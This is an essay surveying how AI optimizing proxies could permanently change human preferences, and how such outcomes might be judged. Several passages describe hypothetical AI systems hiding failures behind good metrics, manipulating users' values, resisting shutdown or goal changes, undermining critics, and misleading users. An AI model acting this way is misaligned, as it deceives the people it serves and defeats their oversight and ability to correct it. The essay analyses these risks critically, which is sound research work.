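Regulatory capture is another, because people who profit from a system will lobby to protect it, as Clarke thinks Facebook did when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. Ambiguity could also make it harder for people to act together, since they would be getting richer for a while and could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. AI-generated misinformation could make this worse even if nobody believed it, by splitting the attention of the people trying to understand the problem.

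Dependency is harder to overcome. Clarke expects that if research suggested that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would modify the grid and try to refute the research, but would be unlikely to give up electricity. People would also lose the skills they needed to manage without AI. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, countries would probably close most of their medical and law schools to save money.

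Finally, Clarke expects opposition from the AI systems themselves. They might make the measured results look so good that people didn't realise anything was wrong, and eventually manipulate people's values too. He cites Russell's claim about feeds as an example. They might also openly resist attempts to switch them off or change their goals, because either would lower the numbers they were maximizing.

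Clarke thinks incentives, capture and ambiguity would mostly cause delay, while dependency and opposition could make the situation permanent. Shah also named dependency and opposition as his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

How much opposition to expect depends on how general the systems are. If Clarke's AI police service only had to minimize complaints by the end of each day, it wouldn't run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, because the campaign wouldn't work in time. It might still influence people in small ways that reduced complaints that day. Myopic feeds are limited in the same way.

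Clarke suggests that a more general system might plan against its critics by dividing their attention between issues, cutting funding for research on better AI, or undermining opposition leaders. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, thought that developers would have strong incentives to build such systems because long-term planning is useful to anyone who wants money or power. If she is right, a world with only narrow systems may not last long enough for anyone to find out how permanent their effects are.

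### What the historical cases show

Two of Clarke's precedents bear on whether lock-in requires resistance. One is the British colonisation of New Zealand, which involved plenty of resistance. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They traded land for guns and metal tools, partly because any tribe without guns was in danger from tribes that had them. The trade initially made them better off, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. But once the British had established themselves, they used manipulation, confiscation and war to get what they wanted. By 1872 the British had a great deal of influence over the country's future.

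Agriculture is a better precedent for lock-in without a plan. Farming may have made people less healthy for thousands of years, though researchers disagree about some of the evidence. Farmers' numbers gave them military and political power over nearby foragers. After a few generations, farmers couldn't have gone back to foraging, because they had too many people to feed and had probably lost some of the skills. This could happen without anyone intending it, and even if the farmers disliked farming.

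However, farming communities could still change how they farmed. Agriculture lasted, but particular bad ways of doing it didn't have to.

### Whether lock-in needs power-seeking

Critics of Clarke's list similarly argue that none of his five mechanisms could plausibly cause a permanent catastrophe unless AI systems sought power. Dependency might explain why people can't give up AI, but not why they couldn't improve it. Banning social media would be hard, for example, but YouTube has changed what its recommendations optimize more than once. Short-term incentives and ambiguity already cause trouble, and the critics see no reason they should become much worse over hundreds of years. If regulatory capture lasted forever, the people who controlled the AI would be mainly at fault. The remaining mechanism, opposition from AI systems, plainly involves seeking power.

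Even some people who take Christiano's scenario seriously accept much of this. They think the problem could get locked in mainly through AI systems that gain power in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Without such systems, they think, optimizing the wrong measures would do a lot of harm, as a failing school system does, but wouldn't threaten humanity's whole future.

There are also more general reasons to doubt that narrow systems could cause a permanent catastrophe. People usually restrict technologies that turn out to be very harmful, so unprecedented harm from AI might lead to unprecedented support for stopping it. And millions of systems with different goals wouldn't obviously push society in one direction, because many of their effects might cancel out.

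*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* adds a small historical example. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented a powerful method for solving optimization problems, and later used it to plan his own diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he took vinegar off the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. No one had to keep following the method's bad diet advice, and it was still very useful for other problems.

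Dantzig noticed the problem at once because optimizing his diet could not make him like that much vinegar. If the computer had made his food 1% more sour each month, and he had grown used to it, he might have ended up eating a strange diet without objecting to it.

### How far preference change escapes the objection

An AI system can change what people want without seeking power or opposing anybody, although Clarke classes the manipulation of values under opposition. In simulations, even feeds that only predicted the next click made readers' interests drift.

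Preference change also undermines the reply about dependency. People can improve a system they depend on if they notice its faults and want to fix them. Likewise, an unprecedented harm will attract unprecedented opposition only if people regard it as a harm.

In some cases, narrow systems may not be clever enough to do this on a large scale. To hide its failures for decades, a police system would have to anticipate surveys, journalists and suspicious officials, and a system that could do that would look more like a general agent with its own plans. Changing people's tastes may be easier. A system can learn from the feedback of billions of people and influence one person without understanding the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough that old data stays useful.

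Preference change doesn't need AI that seeks power. The argument that the change would be permanent is weaker, because people would have to stop objecting and something would have to keep them from objecting again.

### What would bring the objections back

At least five things could restore people's earlier preferences: new generations, groups who never used the system, rival systems, written records and changes in the proxy itself. If each independently had a 1% chance per year of leading to a correction, the bad system would have an even chance of ending within about 14 years. Even if four of the five stopped working completely, the remaining one would give it an even chance of ending within 69 years, so lock-in requires all of them to fail.

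Children are born without their parents' acquired tastes. If a system had taught adults to do without sleep or friends, their children would start out wanting both. New generations would keep objecting unless they adapted before they were old enough to complain effectively. This is possible, but many American students who grew up with social media still wish that everyone around them would quit using it.

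Children are less likely to restore wants that people have to learn. A girl whose parents watch furniture clips all evening won't miss the tutorials if nobody has shown her that a chair can be repaired. A new generation is therefore a better safeguard for basic needs than for crafts, political ideals or demanding art.

People who have never used a system, such as a religious community, a country that banned it, or people who find it dull, can compare its users with themselves. This check would fail only if such people disappeared, took up the system too, or lost any influence over its users. Foragers, for example, couldn't reverse the shift to agriculture because farmers displaced them. But if using a feed made a society less capable, its unexposed neighbours would gain an advantage and could displace it instead.

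Rival systems help only if they influence what people want in different ways. Two video apps that both maximize watch time may compete over whose clips the woman watches, but neither has much reason to revive her interest in tutorials. A rival that charged by results, such as how well her joints held, would have a reason, but it would first need to find customers who still wanted to learn joinery. If almost nobody did, investors might conclude there was no market.

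Records can remind people of something they have forgotten. Reading her old diary, the woman might discover that she once meant to restore her grandmother's table, and want to again. But people can read about an old standard without coming to share it. Someone may learn that his great-grandparents thought it shameful to work on a Sunday, yet feel no shame about doing it himself. Tastes differ in this way from beliefs about how long a glue takes to set, which new measurements can often correct.

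Records can do more if an institution has to act on them. Suppose the feed's charter requires it to teach people to repair furniture, and every year an auditor tests furniture joints made by a sample of viewers. The auditor would find the problem even if no viewer complained. This safeguard fails if viewers can repeal the charter and want to.

The proxy might also change for reasons unrelated to users' original wants. A company might switch from watch time to subscription renewals, or a new technology might replace feeds. People who had adapted to the old system would notice the sudden gap between what they want and what they get more easily than they would notice slow drift. But they would complain about losing what they had become used to, and might push the system back to where it was last year, which is far from what they wanted twenty years ago. A change of proxy helps most if it happens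 to restore something people used to value and gives them time to like it again. It would stop helping if companies chose each new measure for how well it matched their users' current satisfaction.

None of these sources is close to failing completely today. Preference change alone could plausibly delay a correction by decades, particularly where people had to learn the original want. But it is hard to see how it could prevent a correction across a whole society for thousands of years while people kept being born, moving between countries and inventing new products.

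### How AI could remove what normally disrupts societies

Some of those conditions might not last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursued almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years. They define AGI roughly as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

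They break the problem into three parts. First, an institution has to remember its values. Written laws leave much open to interpretation, but an institution could store entire AI minds and consult them about new situations. It could keep copies in many places and use digital error correction to prevent them from changing.

Next, the institution has to stay loyal to those values. AI officials might not have ambitions of their own, as human officials do. If learning about the world gradually changed an AI official's values, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original and ask for its judgement. It could also have several copies vote on decisions. For example, if 11 copies each had a 10% chance of having drifted, and they drifted independently, a majority would have drifted in only about 1 in 3,400 cases. Voting wouldn't help if the same experience had changed them all in the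 same way.

Finally, the institution has to survive. If it started with unchallenged economic and military power, it could make enough loyal AI systems to watch for rivals and stop them from building dangerous weapons. *AGI and Lock-in* names more powerful alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources as the main limits. In his critique *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson also expects any power that dominated Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. He concludes that "forever" isn't really at issue, though that matters little to anyone living under the institution in the meantime.

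People could use AGI to make a temporary change in their preferences permanent. Suppose their tastes had drifted for thirty years, and they then used AGI to ensure that nobody could ever take their feeds away. The AI systems would be doing what people asked. Carl Shulman, one of the paper's co-authors, had expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to undo what the feeds had done, but they would do so only if they still wanted to by the time they had that AI.

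The timing matters because the two stages require different assumptions about alignment. In the first stage, tastes drift because developers can't get AI to pursue what people really care about and use proxies instead. In the second stage, AI has to follow complicated values reliably for millions of years. If developers learned how to do that early, people could ask for systems that served their original wants, and there would be less drift to lock in.

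This scenario partly escapes the objection about power-seeking. Its AI systems don't pursue unintended goals, but the institution has to stay dominant in order to last, so somebody has given it the job of holding on to power. Critics could fairly say that power-seeking still makes the result permanent, even though people chose it.

It also isn't clear that people would choose to make the change permanent. Someone can love her feed and still think it foolish to guarantee that she will have it for a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what would be feasible, and it accepts that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

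The paper describes a way for values to settle without much deliberate effort. Technological progress might reach its limits, so that new inventions no longer disrupt anything. People might stop dying of old age, which would slow the changes that come with new generations. AI might become easy to align with any goal and equally good at pursuing all of them, so no set of values would have much advantage over the others. Together, these conditions would weaken several of the things that bring objections back, even if no AI system sought power. The world of 2026 is far from meeting these conditions.

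Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarizes an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill. It lists six developments that could have extremely persistent effects: institutions that AGI enforces, worldwide concentration of power among a few people or groups, large-scale settlement of space, beings that never have to die, newly designed kinds of beings, and people making lasting changes to themselves.

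Self-modification and designed beings seem especially relevant to preference change. At present, the woman's taste for clips might fade if she spent six months without them. If she could edit her own mind, she might decide to make the taste permanent, because by then she would be happy with it. If parents or companies could design children to enjoy whatever the feeds supplied, a new generation would no longer bring back even the basic human wants. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, saw no sharp line between using education to reduce crime and rewiring people's brains to make them perfectly law-abiding. A system that optimized its measure hard enough could move gradually from one to the other.

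Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the full version of MacAskill's argument, estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how much possible futures differ in value, so he expects events this century to settle a substantial part of how good the future will be. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control, which conflicts with the view that only power-seeking AI could make bad outcomes permanent. But this is a personal estimate, and MacAskill says he isn't confident that the developments the paper discusses will happen. The figure also covers every kind of persistent effect, with no separate estimate for preferences that AI has changed.

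### Selection without a planner

So far, power-seeking has meant that a person or an AI system tries to hold on to power. But products can also become hard to remove because companies keep the ones that users defend.

In a hypothetical market, half of the chatbots are plain and half have a manner that people grow attached to. Each year, companies withdraw 30% of the plain ones. They plan to withdraw 30% of the others too, but users protest, so they withdraw only 10%. The companies then fill the gaps with new versions of the surviving chatbots, in proportion to the number of each kind left. After ten years, about 93% of the chatbots on the market are the kind people grow attached to. This happens even if no chatbot predicts its withdrawal and no company sets out to make its products hard to withdraw.

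These numbers are invented, but the protests over GPT-4o show that the first step can happen. Profit could have a similar effect. If chatbots that mislead their users make more money, companies will tend to keep them, even if nobody meant them to mislead.

MacAskill describes something like this in whole cultures. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes a passage in which he writes that the predominant culture "tends to entrench itself" and that the world fills up with cultures whose traits help them persist. According to Hanson, MacAskill's remedy is a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. That might prevent the most self-protective culture from winning, but it would also weaken the rivals and outsiders who could otherwise revive objections.

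A chatbot that lasts because people love it may or may not count as influence-seeking AI, depending on what it means to "act to" keep power. On a strict reading, the system has to make plans, use a model of the world to compare them, and recognise that having power would help. A well-loved chatbot may do none of this. On a looser reading, the system only has to behave in a way that preserves its influence, and to do so because similar systems survived. A rose grows thorns to protect itself in this looser sense, without planning to.

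If we accept the looser reading, the critics are right that lock-in through users' loyalty involves influence-seeking. But the claim is then less informative about AI. Cigarettes and soap operas would also count as influence-seeking, since their makers keep the versions that customers come back to, and neither has locked in anything for a thousand years. Researchers could also miss the danger if they looked only at what AI systems are planning. Shah pointed out that researchers can inspect a machine-learning system more easily than a human brain. But they could thoroughly inspect a system that users are loyal to and find no plan, because the pattern is in which products companies keep. To find it, they would have to compare the products that companies withdrew with the ones they meant to withdraw but didn't.

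On the strict reading, the critics' claim is false, because preference change and selection could together preserve a bad system without any AI seeking power. But the protection would be fairly weak. Selection favours whatever worked against past threats, such as a company's plan to retire an old model. It can't prepare a system for a new kind of law or rival, whereas a system that planned ahead might prepare itself. The system's users or maker could respond to a new threat on its behalf, but they could also lose interest, or the maker could go out of business. This protection could extend a bad period considerably, but making that period last thousands of years would probably take one of the more drastic developments that MacAskill and *AGI and Lock-in* describe.

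Developers who fear systems that plan to keep power need ways to detect and control them. A simpler precaution against unplanned selection is to make decisions before anyone becomes attached to a system. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep humanity's options open. A company could do this on a small scale by announcing each chatbot's retirement date on the day it is released. Users might still get the date postponed, as GPT-4o's users did, but the company would have to decide openly to keep the product instead of letting it continue by default.

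## By whose preferences the outcome would be a loss

If a company retires a chatbot on schedule, users who are happy with it could fairly ask what harm this prevents. A whole society might one day ask the same about retiring all its AI systems. If everybody had come to want what the systems supplied, nobody would feel that anything had gone wrong. Calling that a catastrophe would require a standard other than people's current satisfaction.

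Different standards give opposite verdicts even on the 20-session example, where content B always produced 0.6 units of engagement and content A rose from 0.2 to 1.0 as the user grew to like it. If we treat engagement as a measure of what she valued, these are the totals:

| Taste used to judge | 20 sessions of A | 20 sessions of B |
|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | 4 | 12 |
| Her taste at the time of each session | 16.4 | 12 |
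| Her final taste | 20 | 12 |

Getting A instead of B left her 8 units worse off by her original taste and 8 units better off by her final taste, even if everyone agrees about what the feed showed her and how she responded.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers often describe an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, *s*, and takes an action, *a*. The state then changes, and a fixed reward function, *R*, scores the result. The system tries to get the highest total score it can.

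A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds the cognitive state of the person the system serves, written θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The total is now

$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$,

and somebody has to decide which θ to use at each step.

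In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. No way of acting is best by both standards, because the original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them.

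We can't tell from the numbers alone whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should count. If the same numbers described physiotherapy exercises that Bob hated at first and later valued, most of us would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics describes a different situation. They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose evaluations count and how much influence they allow.

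### Original preferences

Judging a system by what people wanted at the start seems safe, because the system gets no credit for making them easier to please. Under this standard, the feed would have shown B.

The main objection to judging outcomes by people's existing preferences is that it rules out growth. A slaveholding society that judged its future this way would count abolition as a loss. Experiences such as becoming a parent can also change what individuals value in ways they couldn't have appreciated beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites her work as a reason not to anchor people to their current values.

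Optimizing for people's original preferences doesn't remove a system's incentive to influence them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way. If he loses interest by chance, it will revive his interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and point out that asking Bob for his preferences periodically may not help, since he will ask to stay a conspiracy theorist.

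They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step −10.

### Final preferences

The case for using people's final preferences is that people often judge more wisely in hindsight. Someone who has finished a hard course can judge it better than someone who is about to start.

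This standard rewards manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. In Bob's case, a system that used his final preferences would convert him even if it could act only once.

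Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment is only a partial improvement. Converting Bob loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at the second, so it produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

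Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, discusses an older version of this problem that doesn't involve AI. He uses the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls the result an adaptive preference, which has become the standard term. In the title chapter, he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if their circumstances have shaped those wants. By that test, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

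In his preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton separates two objections in Elster's argument. The first is that if people's preferences adapted completely to any situation, every policy would satisfy them and the standard would give no guidance. The second is that it seems false that the fox does as well without the grapes as he would with them.

Elster doesn't condemn all adaptation. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train herself to want only what she can have, whereas the fox's desires change "behind his back". The woman with the furniture feed would be more like the Stoic if she had decided that joinery was too much trouble and that she would rather relax, and more like the fox if the feed wore down her interest without her noticing.

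The comparison isn't perfect, because the fox gets nothing and she gets videos she enjoys. She may have given up on tutorials because they stopped appearing, and separately developed a real taste for clips. Elster's argument applies much better to her giving up on tutorials than to her new taste for clips.

### Giving weight to both

Perhaps earlier and later preferences should both count. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves should guide a rational choice.

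In the 20-session example, suppose her final taste gets weight *w* and her original taste gets the rest. Then A is worth

$4(1-w) + 20w = 4 + 16w$,

while B is worth 12 either way. A is better if *w* is more than one half, and B is better if it is less. The method accepts that both tastes matter, but the answer still depends on the weights.

Giving equal weight to a person's preferences in every year of life would favour whoever changes those preferences early, though it might seem fair. If a feed changes a woman's taste at 25, her preferences over the next sixty years may outweigh those of the younger self who objected. If a society were locked into new preferences for thousands of years, the later generations content with them would outweigh the original generation by even more.

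Economists have used similar weights to describe how people choose their own preferences. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues model people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. For example, a man who moves to a quiet village for work might decide to become someone who likes quiet. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives to the worldview she expects to have, relative to her current one.

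If the weight in the equation above were the user's own flexibility, a fairly flexible user would choose to acquire the taste for A. This is a good reason not to treat every change that makes people easier to satisfy as damage. But the model covers changes people choose for themselves, and a feed's users usually haven't chosen the change. A completely flexible person would also accept any change that left her satisfied enough, so we can't use her flexibility to judge which changes are good for her.

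### What people would have wanted anyway

Another option is to judge a system by the preferences people would have developed without it. One of the "safe shifts" for recommender systems tries to do this. This standard allows people to grow but gives a system no credit for changes it causes.

A neutral baseline is hard to find. Without her feed, the woman would still see television, advertisements and friends who use feeds of their own. If a society had relied on AI for a century, nobody could say what its people would have come to want without it.

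Even a known baseline might be a bad one. Without any AI, someone might have stayed addicted to gambling or never learned to read. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. For an educational system, they suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison. That seems sensible, but choosing a tutor as the baseline already involves a judgement about what counts as good influence.

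Carroll and colleagues add that this standard rules out AI helping people improve more than they would have alone. It can still encourage bad influence. Derek would have kept his ambition without any help, so a system serving the preferences he would have had anyway would push him into poetry too.

### Avoiding harm by any standard

Carroll and colleagues also tried stricter rules. One requires the system to leave people's preferences exactly as they would have developed without it. In most of their examples, only a system that did nothing could comply. Another makes the system look only one step ahead, but it may then choose clickbait, which gets attention immediately and reduces the user's trust later.

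Their proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the person the system could bring about rates the outcome at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

The two versions of Bob disagree so completely that the system can only leave him alone. Kanwal and Tran think the rule would often lead to inaction in real situations.

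In the 20-session example, though, the rule can be too permissive. If the feed doing nothing is worth zero to the user, A passes, because it is worth at least 4 by every taste she could have. B passes too, but it doesn't rule out A, because A is better by her final taste. Now suppose she could spend each session on a hobby worth 0.4 to her by any of her tastes. The feed doing nothing would then be worth 8, so A would fail because it is worth less than that by her original taste, while B would still pass. Whether the rule lets the feed change her therefore depends on what else she could be doing.

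Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their evidence is a set of small examples they designed, which show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. However, they assumed that the system knew exactly how people's preferences worked and would change, so better data wouldn't remove the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

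### Preferences on reflection

We could instead ask what people would want if they were well informed and had thought carefully. The woman might decide that she preferred clips after all, or be dismayed at how little she had learned. Unlike her original preferences, this standard allows her to change her mind for good reasons.

But AI systems can shape how people reflect, too. Someone who has discussed every decision with a flattering assistant for ten years may reflect using reasons it gave her, and ask it whether those reasons are good. She might sincerely endorse a life she would have rejected after ten years with a more critical adviser.

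We can partly address this by checking whether she still endorses her life under different influences. For example, we might ask her to spend six months without the assistant and talk to people who disagree with her. If she still endorses her life after that, her answer is better evidence than a satisfaction survey. This test would be hard to run in a society where everyone used similar assistants, because few people could offer an independent view.

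### A good life, whatever people want

Some philosophers and economists think that certain things matter to a person's life even if that person doesn't mind lacking them. In his capability approach, Amartya Sen assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. He doesn't rely on how satisfied they are, partly because deprived people, especially women, often adjust their wants to what they can get.

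In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She has drawn up a list of central capabilities, which she derives from the requirements of human dignity (*Sen's Capability Approach*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Interview with Martha Nussbaum* (2003), she says that a society falls short of justice if it doesn't secure a threshold level of these capabilities for people.

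Nussbaum describes women in rural India who had put up with very poor conditions. After a programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they were far more discontented and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from their local government. Judged by satisfaction alone, the programme made things worse. The women may, however, have wanted better conditions all along and only needed to learn that these were possible, in which case the programme changed their beliefs rather than their preferences.

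This approach gives grounds for criticising a society whose people are contented but ill, uneducated or unable to take part in politics. It gives less reason to object in the case of the woman and her furniture, because no plausible list of basic capabilities includes joinery, and she could still look up a tutorial if she wanted one. Her loss would be more serious on this view if a whole society lost so many of the teachers and skills that nobody who wanted to learn the craft could.

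One objection is that someone has to write the list of capabilities. Sen's approach leaves much of this open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes it as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being. If the public chooses which capabilities matter, its choices may change when its wants do. Experts may instead impose their own tastes on people who have good reasons to live differently. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* adds that the approach sometimes judges people's lives by whether their desires are fulfilled, so adaptation can be a problem for it too.

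### How the change came about

Some researchers have recently tried to avoid ranking preferences by looking at how people acquired them. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that changes in values can be legitimate or illegitimate, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects there is something valuable in it and keeps going to concerts until he hears it. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The result is the same, but the first man directed the change and could have stopped at any time. The third does so because a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about jazz. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because although nobody forced him to change, he didn't set out to, and the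 system may have made it harder for him to stop and think.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, gives a fuller list of conditions. People should have meaningful options and understand the relevant consequences. They should be able to refuse or leave, revise their aims later, and help govern the systems that structure their choices. Ruan argues that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with a commitment someone has made knowingly and can still revise.

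The change in the woman's tastes looks doubtful under these conditions. She could close the app whenever she liked, but nobody told her that her tastes might change, and she had no say in what the feed optimized. The change would look less doubtful if the app had warned her that she was watching fewer tutorials and asked whether she minded.

Kanwal and Tran turn similar ideas into five constraints on an AI system. It should avoid creating lasting conflict between a person's momentary wants and deeper values, and the person should afterwards endorse the whole course of events. It should not shift preferences more than a set amount from a baseline. It shouldn't increase factual errors that affect what people want, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

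The constraint on factual errors would forbid a feed from encouraging the woman to think clips were teaching her joinery. But a feed could satisfy the first two constraints by changing her completely. Once she no longer wanted to learn, she would feel no conflict, and she would pass the test of endorsement because Kanwal and Tran measure it by the person's final preferences. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the limit on influence, which needs a baseline.

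They say they also want to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline at each moment. This is a better safeguard against slow drift. The user's taste for A rises by only 0.1 per session, so a speed limit of 0.2 per session would never stop it, while a limit of 0.2 on the distance would stop it after two sessions.

Some evidence suggests that people care about this kind of protection. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The researchers classified people's own statements, so the remaining 82% may not have considered the subject.

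Judging the process has problems too. People may be allowed to leave but find it hard, like the students who stayed on TikTok because their friends were there. People can also click through a warning without reading it. And children acquire most of their first values without understanding or agreeing to the process, so ordinary upbringing would fail a strict version of these conditions. A more reasonable version would require that children be able to question those values later.

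### Lost potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent dystopia would also qualify. Ord counts such a world as a catastrophe even if its inhabitants want it, provided they are mistaken and it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

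The loss has to be permanent and very large. A society locked into duller videos but that kept its science, friendships and political freedom probably wouldn't qualify. Whether a more thoroughly changed society would qualify depends on how we measure the value of the futures it lost.

If we judge by how satisfied people end up, a contented society has suffered a catastrophe only if some other future would have been far more satisfying, or would have let many more people live satisfied lives. If we judge by people's original preferences, a society that has moved far enough from them has suffered a catastrophe, but so has one that once accepted slavery and permanently rejected it. If we judge by what people would have wanted without AI, we might reach either verdict, since nobody could work out how centuries of history would have gone without it.

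It is more useful to ask what the society's members would think on reflection. If they would be appalled by their society once they properly understood the alternatives, the outcome would be a catastrophe, and the loss would be just as great if none of them could still reflect in this way. On a capability account, the outcome would be a loss if people could never again do things such as learn, form relationships and govern themselves, even if they no longer wanted to.

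The conditions on process count against almost any lock-in, because people who can never revise their aims have lost something whatever those aims are. This fits Ord's emphasis on keeping good futures open. But a society that had permanently lost the desire to torture people would also have closed off some futures, and hardly anyone would regret that. To call a particular lock-in a catastrophe, we still have to say what was valuable about the futures it ruled out, which requires either a view about what makes a life good or trust in what people would choose on reflection.
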